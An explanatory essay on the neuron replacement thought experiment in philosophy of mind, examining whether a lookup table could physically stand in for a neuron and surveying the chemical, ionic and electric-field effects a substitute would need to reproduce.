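# Replacing Neurons One at a Time: Can a Lookup Table Do a Neuron's Physical Work Without Its Internals?

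## The thought experiment and the assumption it rests on

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces a conscious person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial devices that do the same job, until no living neuron remains. The person still talks and acts as before, and the question is what has happened to her experience. Philosophers have used the thought experiment mainly to defend substrate independence, the claim that a mind or an experience does not depend on the material that realises it, provided the material is organised in the right way.

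Writers who use the thought experiment usually assume that the device has the same effects on neighbouring cells as the neuron did, and then move on to experience. This assumption is a substantial claim about physics and biology, because it requires that something with quite different internals can have the same effects on living tissue. The hardest test of the claim is a device with almost no internal workings, the lookup table, which is a stored list that pairs each possible input, or history of inputs, with an output.

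### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its membrane, a film of fatty molecules a few millionths of a millimetre thick, separates the fluid inside the cell from the fluid outside. The two fluids hold different amounts of sodium, potassium and other ions (electrically charged atoms), which produces a voltage across the membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels let particular ions through when open, and this changes the voltage. Once the voltage rises past a threshold, sodium channels open in a cascade, and the voltage shoots up and drops back within a millisecond or so. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike makes the cell release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and opens channels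 in the next cell. That cell's voltage then rises or falls a little, and enough small rises together set off a new spike.

Simulated neurons can be much simpler than real ones. The toy visual cortex in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) has five identical neurons, each with only sodium, potassium and leak channels. When a spike reaches a synapse, the conductance there rises over 2 milliseconds and then decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Each spike also halves the strength of a synapse between cortical cells, and the strength recovers with a time constant of one second. So even in this model, two identical spikes can have different effects, depending on how much the sending cell fired just beforehand. A cell or device's internal state is whatever it retains from its past that affects its later outputs.

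A neuron's boundary behaviour is everything the cell does to its surroundings and how that depends on what the surroundings do to it. Spikes and neurotransmitter release are the familiar part. A substitute, meaning any artificial device that takes a neuron's place, must reproduce this behaviour to leave the surrounding tissue undisturbed.

### Functional organisation

The philosophical vocabulary comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares mental states to door stops, which are door stops because of what they do. Both wood and brass can stop doors, so perhaps creatures without neurons can have pains. Philosophers call this idea, that different materials can play the same role, multiple realisability.

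Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the idea of organisation an exact form. To specify a functional organisation, one lists:

- a number of abstract components;
- a number of possible states for each component;
- the dependency relations, which fix how each component's state follows from the earlier states of all the components and from inputs to the system, and how the system's outputs follow from those earlier states.

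A physical system realises the organisation if it divides into the specified number of parts, each with the specified number of states, and the causal relations among the parts match those on the list. The specification includes nothing else, and in particular nothing about material.

The same brain has many organisations, depending on the grain, or how finely we divide its parts and their states. At a very coarse grain, it is perhaps a system of two components, the hemispheres. Chalmers wants a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, but allows that a coarser one might be too.

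Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that systems with the same organisation at that level of detail have the same experiences, including the same qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise a sleeping twin would count as sharing a waking person's organisation, even though their experiences differ. Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature rather than a logical truth. He thinks a silicon copy without experience is conceivable, as is a world without relativity, but that this is no evidence about whether such a copy could occur.

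### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

The neuron-replacement thought experiment began in a dispute about meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rule book for Chinese symbols and sending out correct answers without understanding a word. He concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, and that a thinking machine would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

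In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary printed alongside Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) supposed that integrated circuit chips replace more and more of a person's brain cells, each programmed to preserve the input-output function of the cell it replaces. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would probably keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it, which he found astonishing. He challenged Searle to name the level at which the right stuff is found, whether cells, proteins or atoms, and claimed that a simulation in the wrong stuff could match the brain perfectly at any level Searle chose. Few statements of the physical assumption in the literature are as confident, but Pylyshyn gave no argument for it. Later retellings, including *Does neural computation feel like something?*, present his case as one about consciousness,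 but his own text concerned reference and meaning.

Steven Savitt joined the debate in the same journal in 1982 with a short piece called *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply*. The brain simulator reply is the objection to Searle that a program that reproduced a Chinese speaker's neuron firings would understand Chinese. Chalmers lists Savitt's piece among the early discussions of neural replacement (his text dates it 1980, his bibliography 1982).

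*The Story of a Brain*, a 1981 work of fiction by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, leaves the neurons alone and replaces the connections between them. Scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and feed it pleasant experiences. When an accident splits the hemispheres, they fit the cut surface of each half with an "impulse cartridge" that delivers, on a fixed programme, the impulses the other half would have sent. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and cartridge, and the keepers still believe that the man is enjoying himself. Their belief starts to look absurd when one of them works out that a single neuron of each type, firing once, should be enough for every experience anyone could want. Like a lookup table, a cartridge stores its outputs in advance, but it plays them whatever happens around it, whereas a table's output depends on its input.

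In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff replaces brain tissue in large pieces rather than one neuron at a time. A gadget of wires and transistors replaces the visual cortex and, by stipulation, keeps the same causal relations with the rest of the brain. In another version, a surgeon replaces only the left half, which handles the right side of the visual field, while the patient sleeps. Throughout the next day, the patient treats both sides of a printed page as looking alike. If the right side did look different, nothing the patient said, did or thought could ever reflect the difference, because the rest of the brain receives the same input as before. Zuboff calls that absurd, concludes that the experience is unchanged, and extends the reasoning chunk by chunk to the whole brain.

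Cuda (1985) imagined homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about neurophysiology, each with a device that can read and change a neuron's state. A man called Fred agrees to a series of operations, and in the first, surgeons remove a single neuron. Cuda was arguing against physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it would grant consciousness to things like a brain simulator made of water pipes. He calls this position chauvinism in his title, *Against Neural Chauvinism*. A theory of mind is chauvinist, as *The China Brain* uses the word, if it denies mental properties to systems that have them.

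The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wider public in a 1988 book. In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) credits him with the version in which electronic neurons with the same input and output gradually replace the biological ones, and with the view that conscious experience would not change at all. Özkural objects that Moravec seems to require only equivalent electrical signalling and to disregard the brain's other states, including its chemistry.

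Searle returned to the subject in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon spreads through his brain, while his outward behaviour stays the same. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice report a red object. His chips do their job perfectly, and his experience disappears anyway. Searle also considered a patient who slides into paralysis as the chips go in. Those chips have failed at their job, and Chalmers sets the case aside because the new system no longer has the old organisation.

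### Chalmers's chip

Chalmers's own version starts by replacing one neuron with a silicon chip. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that arrive at the site into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result into the appropriate electrical and chemical outputs. Chalmers requires that the chip perform "precisely the same local function as the neuron". He says the swap makes no difference to the system's functional organisation as long as the chip's input-output function is right.

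Next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. An ordinary digital link can join the two chips, so the transducers and effectors between them are no longer needed. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edge, and in the final case no biochemical mechanism plays an essential part. Chalmers adds that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do non-trivial work, they also count as components and chips replace them.

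The chemical demands are therefore heaviest on a chip with living neighbours. A lone chip must interact with every neighbour chemically, whereas a chip deep inside a replaced region exchanges only digital signals and no longer has to imitate a cell's outward physics. The gradual route to an all-silicon brain starts with the lone chip, so the ease of the last swap doesn't show that the first would be easy.

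### The argument in four steps

Without the chips, homunculi and gadgets, the argument runs like this:

1. A substitute can match one neuron's boundary behaviour.
2. The rest of the brain then carries on as before.
3. Surgeons can repeat the swap for every neuron.
4. Experience does not change along the way.

If all four steps hold, a brain with no neurons left has the experiences the original would have had, so the biological material was never essential to those experiences.

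Zuboff's reason for step 2 is that the remaining tissue can respond only to what reaches it. This supports step 2 only if the match in step 1 covers everything that reaches that tissue. If a substitute reproduces only the spikes, while the neighbouring cells also respond to something else the old neuron did, their activity will drift away from its former course. So a defender who makes step 1 easier by asking for a looser match puts step 2 at risk, unless there is a principled rule for which physical differences may be ignored.

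Repeating the replacement in step 3 also requires that every type of cell can be replaced, and that mismatches too small to matter in one cell do not add up over the 10^11 neurons Chalmers estimates.

Step 4 needs its own argument because the other three steps concern what tissue and devices do, and all three could be true while experience gradually disappeared, as Searle describes. Chalmers gives two arguments, one about qualia that fade during the replacement and one about qualia that "dance" when someone switches a circuit back and forth between neurons and silicon.

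Both Chalmers and Zuboff anticipate the worry that no suitable device could exist. Chalmers sees no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle, since prosthetic limbs already exist. If silicon could not do a neuron's local job, perhaps because neurons do something uncomputable (he sees little evidence that they do), then no silicon system would share the brain's organisation, and silicon would have no bearing on his principle. Zuboff goes further, holding that even if nothing could in fact replace the visual cortex, merely imagining a device that did shows that visual experience depends only on the cortex's causal role.

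These replies defend only the claim that if a system has the same organisation, it has the same experience. They do not show that any particular foreign material can have that organisation. The conclusion that a mind could actually exist in silicon, or in any other material, still depends on step 1 being true of that material.

### Why the lookup table

Chalmers's condition on the first swap mentions only the neuron's input-output function, so a lookup table with the right entries would seem to qualify. Its makers work out every output beforehand, and in use the device only finds the entry for the current input or input history and passes the stored output to the effectors. (Ned Block's table-driven machine does the same for the behaviour of a whole person.) One more naturally pictures Chalmers's chip as running a model of the cell, with one number for the membrane voltage and others for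 the fraction of each kind of channel that is open. Such a chip would differ from the neuron in material but still have a good deal in common with it, since a value inside it would rise and fall as the neuron's voltage would have done. The table has no such value, so if matching a neuron from the outside requires anything of what goes on inside, the table is the case that should reveal it.

The lookup table raises two questions. The first is whether step 1 is physically possible with a table, meaning that some combination of table, transducers and effectors could do to the neighbouring tissue everything the neuron did. If so, the second is whether step 4 would also hold, with experience unchanged as tables replaced one neuron after another.

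People who agree that biology matters can disagree about which of these steps fails. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar contrasts Block with the philosopher Rosa Cao. Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function it performs, so a flawless functional stand-in could still lack experience. He therefore disputes step 4. Cao thinks biology matters because only biological material can perform the functions that consciousness needs, which amounts to doubting step 1. Pelczar himself holds that a brain's internal wiring is irrelevant to whether it sustains a mind, so long as its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. According to what he calls mainstream functionalism, which he describes as the dominant view, the detailed neuron-level processing throughout the brain is essential. A brain with a table in place of each cell is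 an awkward case for that view, because it keeps all the connections between the cells but none of the workings inside them.

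## How a lookup table would stand in for one neuron

Suppose a surgeon has removed a neuron and wants to put a lookup table in its place. The device repeats four steps, say once every millisecond:

1. Transducers sample the inputs. At each synapse where another cell used to signal to the neuron, a sensor checks whether transmitter arrived during that millisecond and records a 1 or a 0.
2. The device strings these digits together into one long binary number, the address.
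3. It reads the entry at that address.
4. Effectors carry out the entry. If the entry is "spike", they release transmitter onto the cells the neuron used to signal to. Otherwise they do nothing.

The makers filled in the entries beforehand by recording the original cell or running a very good model of it. Sampling loses some information, because a 1 leaves out how much transmitter arrived and when in the millisecond it came. Finer sampling recovers this detail but makes the address longer.

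### Why present inputs are not enough

If the address includes only the current millisecond's input, the device fails, because a neuron's response also depends on its past. An input may push the voltage over the threshold if it arrives just after several others, but not if it arrives alone. A neuron that has just fired is also briefly unable to fire again. The table has only one entry per address, so if the same input should sometimes produce a spike and sometimes not, any entry will sometimes be wrong.

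There are two ways to repair this. One is to lengthen the address to include recent inputs as well as present ones. The other is to add a register, a small memory that holds a code for the device's internal state. The address then consists of that code plus the present inputs, and each entry contains the output and the new code to write into the register.

The first repair also needs a memory, to hold recent inputs until the address no longer includes them. So a table still needs internal state, even if it calculates nothing.

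### A toy neuron

Suppose time moves in steps, and a neuron with two input lines fires if at least three input spikes have arrived in the last three steps, counting the present one. Each step has four possible inputs (neither line, the first, the second or both), so a table indexed by the inputs from all three steps needs 4^3 = 64 rows. A table indexed only by the present input would have four rows, but it couldn't work, because one spike now should make the neuron fire if two others came in the previous two steps, but not if none did.

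How much does a register have to hold? The two previous steps can go in 4^2 = 16 ways. The neuron is indifferent to which line a spike came in on, so only the counts matter, and with zero, one or two spikes in each step there are nine combinations. Two of these can also be merged. If both lines spiked one step ago, it makes no difference whether the step before that had one spike or two. Either way the total has already reached three, so the neuron fires now whatever arrives, and by the next step the older spikes are outside the window. That leaves eight classes of history:

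| Class | Spikes one step ago | Spikes two steps ago | New spikes needed to fire now | New spikes needed to fire at the next step, if none arrive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | cannot fire | cannot fire |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | cannot fire |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | cannot fire |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 |

No two rows have the same pair of entries in the last two columns, so no more classes can be merged. For example, the neuron needs two new spikes to fire now in both class 2 and class 4. But after a silent step, two spikes would make it fire if it started in class 4 and not if it started in class 2, so a device that merged these classes would get one of the two cases wrong.

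With eight states and four possible inputs, the table has 32 rows, compared with 64 in the history table. In a case this small, it still stores more data (128 bits against 64), because each row holds an output bit and a three-bit code for the next state, while each row of the history table holds a single bit.

### What an exact substitute has to keep apart

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that generalises this check. It concerns machines that accept or reject a string of symbols, but the same reasoning covers machines that give an output at every step. Two input histories are equivalent if the same further inputs would always produce the same outputs after both. A machine with finitely many states can exactly reproduce the behaviour if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class and is unique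 except for the names of its states.

An exact substitute must therefore distinguish between any two histories that could lead to different outputs, but it doesn't have to copy the neuron's mechanism.

In one sense, any substitute that exactly matches the neuron's outward behavior does duplicate its internals. Both must distinguish the same eight kinds of past to follow the neuron's rule. Every state of either one therefore falls into one of eight classes, and the same inputs move both from class to class in the same way.

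The substitute needs much less than a copy of the neuron's internals, though. The neuron might store its past in a voltage, a calcium concentration and the fraction of channels that are open, while the register stores it in three bits. The makers can assign the codes in any order, so 101 doesn't stand for more of anything than 100. A huge number of the neuron's physical states may also belong to the same class, for instance because they differ in which individual channels are open, and the substitute can ignore those differences. It can also record differences that the neuron doesn't. For example, the history table's buffer records which line each spike came in on.

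The condition of finitely many classes is restrictive because no finite table can exactly match a cell that follows the standard equations. In those equations, the voltage of a leaky membrane drifts back towards its resting value but never quite reaches it. The cell would therefore keep a trace of every past input forever, and some carefully chosen later input could reveal it. The table's makers would have to round, and they would need some reason to think the rounding harmless. Random fluctuations in a real cell probably swamp the faintest traces.

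### A realistic number of synapses

If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and the address covers the last 100 milliseconds, with one binary digit per synapse per millisecond, the address has 100,000 digits. The table then has 2^100,000 rows, or about 10^30,103, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Even 1,000 synapses is low. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, says a cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, although he cites evidence that only about one in ten substantially affects the cell body.

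A register helps less here than it does with the toy neuron. The inputs in the current millisecond alone can form 2^1,000 patterns, about 10^301, and the table needs a row for each pattern in every state. To shrink the table, the device would have to add up or group the inputs before looking anything up, which would mean doing some of the neuron's computation.

A window of 100 milliseconds is also too short. Synapses that weaken with use can take a second to recover, and an address covering one second has a million binary digits, so the table would need about 10^301,030 rows. Plasticity, the lasting change of synapses and channels with activity, requires a much longer window. The millisecond timing of spikes in two connected cells can change the strength of the synapse between them, and that change outlasts the spikes. In principle, a cell's next output can therefore depend on its entire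 past.

Beniaguev writes a neuron's output as y = f(x, w), where x is the set of incoming spike trains and w is everything about the cell that shapes its response, such as its branching, synapses and ion channels. Because the cell's activity changes w, a full description also needs a rule for how w depends on all earlier inputs, outputs and values of w. For simplicity, he replaces that history with summary statistics of the inputs and uses the values that w eventually settles into. This simplification doesn't work for an exact table, because two histories with the same statistics may leave the cell in different states before w settles.

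Growth causes a different problem, because it changes what the address has to contain. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on small bumps called spines. According to the electron microscope work Beniaguev cites, about ten output fibres from other cells run near each spine and could connect to it but don't. So a cell with 10,000 inputs has about 100,000 potential ones. Either the address includes a digit for every fibre that might ever connect, or somebody has to refit the transducers as the surrounding tissue grows.

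### Chance

Synapses are also unreliable. A spike that reaches the end of an output fibre doesn't always release transmitter. If release is truly random, a given history has no single correct output. Each entry then has to hold a probability for every possible output, and the device needs a source of randomness to choose one.

The address must also grow to include the cell's own past outputs. In a deterministic cell, past inputs determine past outputs, so the table doesn't need to record the outputs separately. If the cell is partly random, the inputs no longer determine the outputs, but past outputs still affect what happens next, because a terminal that has just released transmitter has less left to release.

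Each entry also gets larger. A neuron with 1,000 output synapses has 2^1,000 possible patterns of release in a single millisecond, and in the worst case each pattern needs its own probability. If the terminals release independently of one another given the history, each entry needs only 1,000 probabilities. The rule from the toy neuron still applies, with one change. The device must now distinguish two histories if any possible future has a different probability after one than after the other.

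A substitute like this matches the neuron's probabilities of release, but it can't reproduce the particular releases the neuron would have produced, because the history doesn't determine them. So the claim that the rest of the brain carries on as before can only mean that it carries on in one of the ways it might have anyway.

The table needs no randomness while running if the address covers the cell's whole life, because each row then comes up at most once. The makers could draw all the outcomes at random in advance and store them as fixed answers, and no observer could distinguish the result from a device that drew them during operation.

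### Compact models

The table is enormous because it stores the output for every history separately. Many of a neuron's histories lead to similar outputs, and a device that calculates outputs can use that similarity instead of storing each one.

The best-known demonstration is a 2021 paper that Beniaguev wrote with Idan Segev and Michael London and reprinted in his thesis. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, a large neuron with long branching input fibres (dendrites). They fed the simulation random synaptic input for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained deep neural networks to predict from the same input, for each millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell spiked.

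Ordinary fully connected networks did poorly. A temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the time axis, succeeded with seven layers, 128 channels per layer and an input window covering the preceding 153 milliseconds. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. Its spike predictions scored 0.9911 for area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. The network also did well on clustered and synchronised inputs unlike any in its training. A table for the same window would need more than 10^46,000 rows, even with only 1,000 synapses, whereas the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied.

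The depth came mostly from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when transmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a 43-millisecond window was enough. One hidden unit was enough for the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, leaks and fires at a threshold. The seven layers are an upper bound, since a different design might need fewer.

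A score of 0.9911 is also less exact than it looks, because most milliseconds contain no spike and even a small error rate per millisecond adds up. In the integrate-and-fire test, where the fit was even better, the researchers chose a setting with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, or about two false spikes every second. Some of these are presumably real spikes that the network predicted slightly early or late, but neighbouring cells would still receive them at the wrong time.

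Human neurons appear harder to fit than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares networks trained on models of a human and a rat neuron from cortical layers 2 and 3. Networks of every depth tried fit the human neuron less well. The paper attributes this to human neurons' larger and more complex dendrites, and to their NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

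More recently, in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. They started from recordings of 37 neurons and about 2,000 simulations fitted to those recordings. Each network turns an injected current, plus a few measured features of the cell, into a voltage trace. The networks' voltages differed from the simulations' by 1.7% to 2.7%, but the simulations differed from the real recordings by 13% to 24% in voltage and by 35% to 50% in the number of spikes. Most of the mismatch with real cells therefore came from the simulations, although Ghafourpour and colleagues warn that they had only one or two recordings per cell to compare with.

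Ghafourpour and colleagues also tested the network for one cell type on two neurons it had not been trained on. The voltage error was still under 8%, but the error in the number of spikes was 53%. Knowing a cell's type was not enough to predict its detailed firing, which suggests that a surgeon would need to measure each neuron extensively before replacing it.

*Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues, 2026) accounts for chance by training a network to generate a range of voltage traces for each input current, in the right proportions. This is the nearest thing so far to a compressed table of probabilities. The paper compares the network with an earlier one, NOBLE, which gives a single trace for each combination of current and cell features. At 0.02 nanoamperes, close to the firing threshold, one neuron fired in some simulations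 and stayed silent in others. The new network reproduced both outcomes, but NOBLE never fired. Schofield and colleagues suggest that training pushed NOBLE toward a response between the two outcomes that matches neither. A lookup table that stored the average output would have the same fault.

Each simulation in this work is deterministic, however, and the variability comes from using many simulations with different parameters. As Schofield and colleagues acknowledge, this variability reflects uncertainty about the model rather than the way a single cell varies from trial to trial.

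None of these networks reproduces a living cell's full boundary behaviour, because their targets were only the cell-body voltage and spikes of a simulation. Neighbouring cells respond to what a neuron releases at its terminals and to other exchanges across its membrane, some of which aren't electrical. A network whose input covers only the last 153 milliseconds also can't reproduce plasticity. Still, these results make it implausible that reproducing a neuron's electrical behaviour requires anywhere near 10^30,103 stored answers.

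### Possible in principle or physically possible

A table with 10^30,103 rows is possible in principle, in the sense that its description contains no contradiction and every entry has a definite value, but it is physically impossible because there isn't enough matter to build it.

Even with unlimited matter, the table would be too slow. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that has to answer within a millisecond can't use storage more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal must travel there and back. A ball of silicon of that radius contains roughly 10^45 atoms. At one row per atom, it could hold a table with addresses of about 149 binary digits, which covers 149 synapses for one millisecond or a single synapse for 149 milliseconds. Allowing ten milliseconds for the answer adds only about ten digits to the address.

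Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, objects to artificial neurons in general on the grounds of speed. He argues that a computation's physical material determines how fast it runs, and that speed is part of a neuron's job, just as a self-driving car fails at its job if it takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian. He thinks that simulating even some simple systems past a certain level of detail would take longer than the age of the universe. A commenter, VictorW, replied that he would first like to know whether silicon could do it at all, even if it took more silicon than the Earth contains.

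Parra is right about speed, and his point rules out the giant table. It is less convincing against artificial neurons in general. He doesn't estimate how much of a neuron's physical detail its neighbours respond to, and the compact networks reproduce voltage and spikes much faster than the simulations they imitate. He would answer that those networks leave out the brain's electromagnetic field, which he thinks matters. But whether a substitute has to match that field doesn't depend on how fast computers are.

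The line between a table and a computing chip is also less sharp than it seems. A logic gate with two inputs is in effect a table with four rows, and some programmable chips consist largely of tables with a few inputs each. If engineers wire together enough small tables, feeding the outputs of some into others, the result can run any of the networks above. Splitting the giant table this way reduces the rows to a number they can build, but it also gives the device intermediate steps and internal quantities that the single table lacked.

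Chalmers's principle is conditional, so a case that is possible in principle is enough to test it, and philosophers can legitimately ask what a person would experience if tables replaced all their neurons. But the claim that an actual brain could go through the replacement requires a device that engineers could build from available matter, that fits in the space the neuron left, and that responds in time. One giant table per neuron can't meet those conditions, so if step 1 is true of any real substitute, that substitute does some calculating.

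## What crosses the cell membrane, and why a bare table fails

A lookup table specifies a neuron's outputs but doesn't physically produce them. The entry "spike" has no effect on a neighbouring cell until some piece of hardware releases transmitter onto that cell. This is the weak form of the physical objection to the lookup table, and it applies equally to a device that calculates its outputs. A working substitute also needs transducers, effectors, a store of every material it gives off, and a source of power.

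The amount of hardware a lookup table needs to replace a neuron depends on how many ways the neuron acts on its surroundings. The sizes of these effects vary between cell types and brain regions, so many of the usual figures are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

### Chemical messengers

At a typical excitatory synapse, a spike makes the terminal release a packet of a few thousand molecules of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The gap to the next cell is about 20 nanometres wide. The glutamate concentration in the gap peaks at around one millimolar (a thousandth of a mole per litre) and falls away within a couple of milliseconds. Transporter proteins, mostly on glial cells called astrocytes, then take up the glutamate.

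A terminal that releases dopamine, or some other transmitters, takes many of the molecules back. A substitute for a dopamine cell would therefore have to remove dopamine from the surrounding fluid as well as release it. Otherwise the dopamine would linger and spread to receptors it wouldn't normally reach.

Some messengers travel in the opposite direction, from the receiving cell back to the sender. A neuron whose voltage stays high for a few seconds can produce endocannabinoids, fatty molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis. These drift back to the terminals that contact the cell and can cut transmitter release there by about half for around 20 seconds. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes through membranes in every direction, including into cells that have no synapse with the source. Its concentration is probably a few nanomolar at most, and it disappears within seconds. A substitute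 with sensors on its input side and effectors only on its output side would miss both messengers.

Neurons release and take up growth factors, proteins that help neurons survive and keep their connections. These act over hours or days. A few nanograms per millilitre of nerve growth factor can keep some sensory neurons alive in a dish. Adhesion molecules stick out from both sides of a synapse and bind to each other. A single bond typically withstands a pull of tens of piconewtons (trillionths of a newton). A plain silicon surface would give the neighbouring cell's adhesion molecules nothing to bind to.

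### Ions and direct connections

During a spike, sodium ions enter the cell and potassium ions leave it within a few milliseconds. The potassium concentration is normally about 3 millimolar outside the cell and about 140 inside. Ordinary activity raises the outside concentration by a fraction of a millimolar, and a seizure can raise it to 10 or 12. A rise from 3 to 4 millimolar shifts the voltage at which potassium has no net flow by about 8 millivolts, which brings nearby cells closer to firing. The potassium a neuron releases can therefore affect cells it has no synapse with. Pumps and astrocytes clear the excess over seconds.

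Gap junctions are protein channels that connect the inside of one cell to the inside of another. In the cortex, they are common between certain inhibitory neurons. Current flows through them in both directions in well under a millisecond, and a voltage change in one cell typically produces a change at most a tenth as large in its partner. Molecules of up to roughly 1,000 daltons can also pass, though more slowly, including ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, and several internal signalling molecules. Because these molecules can reach the partner cell, a substitute for the neuron would have to keep a pool of the right ones behind each junction.

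### Glia, blood, heat and movement

Besides exchanging glutamate and potassium with neurons, astrocytes supply them with the raw material for new transmitter and probably some fuel. Active neurons and astrocytes also release substances that widen nearby blood vessels. Local blood flow starts to rise within a second or two, peaks after about five seconds, and can increase by tens of percent. The blood brings oxygen and glucose. A battery-powered substitute would use neither, but it would still have to release the substances that widen the vessels, because neighbouring cells need the blood.

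Neurons also give off heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 0.2 billionths of a watt for each of its 10^11 neurons. A chip that used a millionth of a watt, which is very little by engineering standards, would give off 5,000 times as much heat as the neuron it replaced. One such chip would do little harm, but 10^11 of them would produce 100 kilowatts inside the skull.

The mechanical effects are very small. A spike moves the membrane by about a nanometre. Growing or shrinking fibres push harder on the surrounding tissue, but over minutes or longer.

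### Electric fields

Current that crosses a neuron's membrane also flows through the fluid outside the cell and changes the voltage there. The voltage across a membrane is the inside voltage minus the outside voltage, so this change alters a neighbouring cell's membrane voltage even if no transmitter reaches it. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured the effect in slices of rat cortex, using drugs to block synaptic transmission so that it wouldn't interfere. They could place up to 12 fine glass electrodes in and around large pyramidal neurons in layer 5. One electrode, usually 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body, sent a weak oscillating current into the fluid, while others recorded the voltage inside and just outside the cell. At one cycle per second, the currents produced average fields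 of 0.74 to 5.86 millivolts per millimetre and voltages outside the cell of 0.07 to 0.55 millivolts. These are close to the values in a living brain, which are typically below 5 and 0.5 respectively.

In cells that weren't firing, the field changed the membrane voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a spike requires a rise of about 25 millivolts from rest. The researchers then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field shifted the timing of these spikes, which tended to fall at a particular point in its cycle, but didn't noticeably change their number. The effect was statistically significant for even the weakest field at one cycle per second, but only for the strongest at 30 cycles per second.

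Anastassiou and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If a cell's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts to threshold, it rises by a tenth of a millivolt per millisecond. An extra half millivolt therefore brings the spike forward by 5 milliseconds, which is enough to matter at synapses whose strength depends on the order in which two cells fire. They also tested groups of up to four neighbouring neurons with no working synapses, and found that the shared field pulled their spikes towards the same point in the cycle.

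The electrode in this experiment imitated the combined field of many neurons, so the experiment didn't measure how much a single cell's field affects its neighbours. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) addresses this question with a detailed simulation of two pyramidal neurons whose most excitable parts were 1 micrometre apart. When one fired, the voltage outside the other changed by about 0.2 millivolts. This wasn't enough to trigger a spike, even though the second cell was already receiving some stimulation. It spiked only when Jæger and Tveito reduced the conductivity of the surrounding fluid fiftyfold, far outside the normal range. However, rapid firing in one cell lengthened the interval between the other's spikes by several milliseconds.

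Jæger and Tveito also simulated pairs of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire without any input. Two cells that started out firing 5 milliseconds apart synchronized after about 8 seconds when the distance between them was 1 micrometre. At 5 micrometres, they settled about a millisecond apart after 20 seconds, and at 10 micrometres the effect was much slower. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* reports that neighbouring Purkinje cells do use ephaptic coupling to align their timing. If a surgeon replaced one with a substitute that matched its transmitter release but not its electric field, its neighbours could lose synchrony within seconds.

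The field may also be strongest where a spike ends. Schloetter, Maret and Kleineidam (2025), in *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*, sent spikes from both ends of an earthworm's nerve cord so that they collided and cancelled out. The voltage outside the nerve peaked at 5.2 millivolts where the spikes collided, compared with 2.9 for a spike passing by. Schloetter and colleagues argue that a spike gives off a similar burst of current at an axon terminal, because it ends there too. They support this with a model that agrees with earlier measurements at a synapse onto Purkinje cells. If they are right, a substitute's terminals need to produce an electrical output as well as release transmitter.

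Fields can do more than adjust timing. The Scientist's *Neurons Talk Without Synapses* describes an experiment in which neighbouring neurons in a fruit fly's antenna silenced each other through their fields, which affected how the fly processed smells. John Carlson, the Yale biologist who led the work, said that very few such interactions were known to affect an animal's behaviour.

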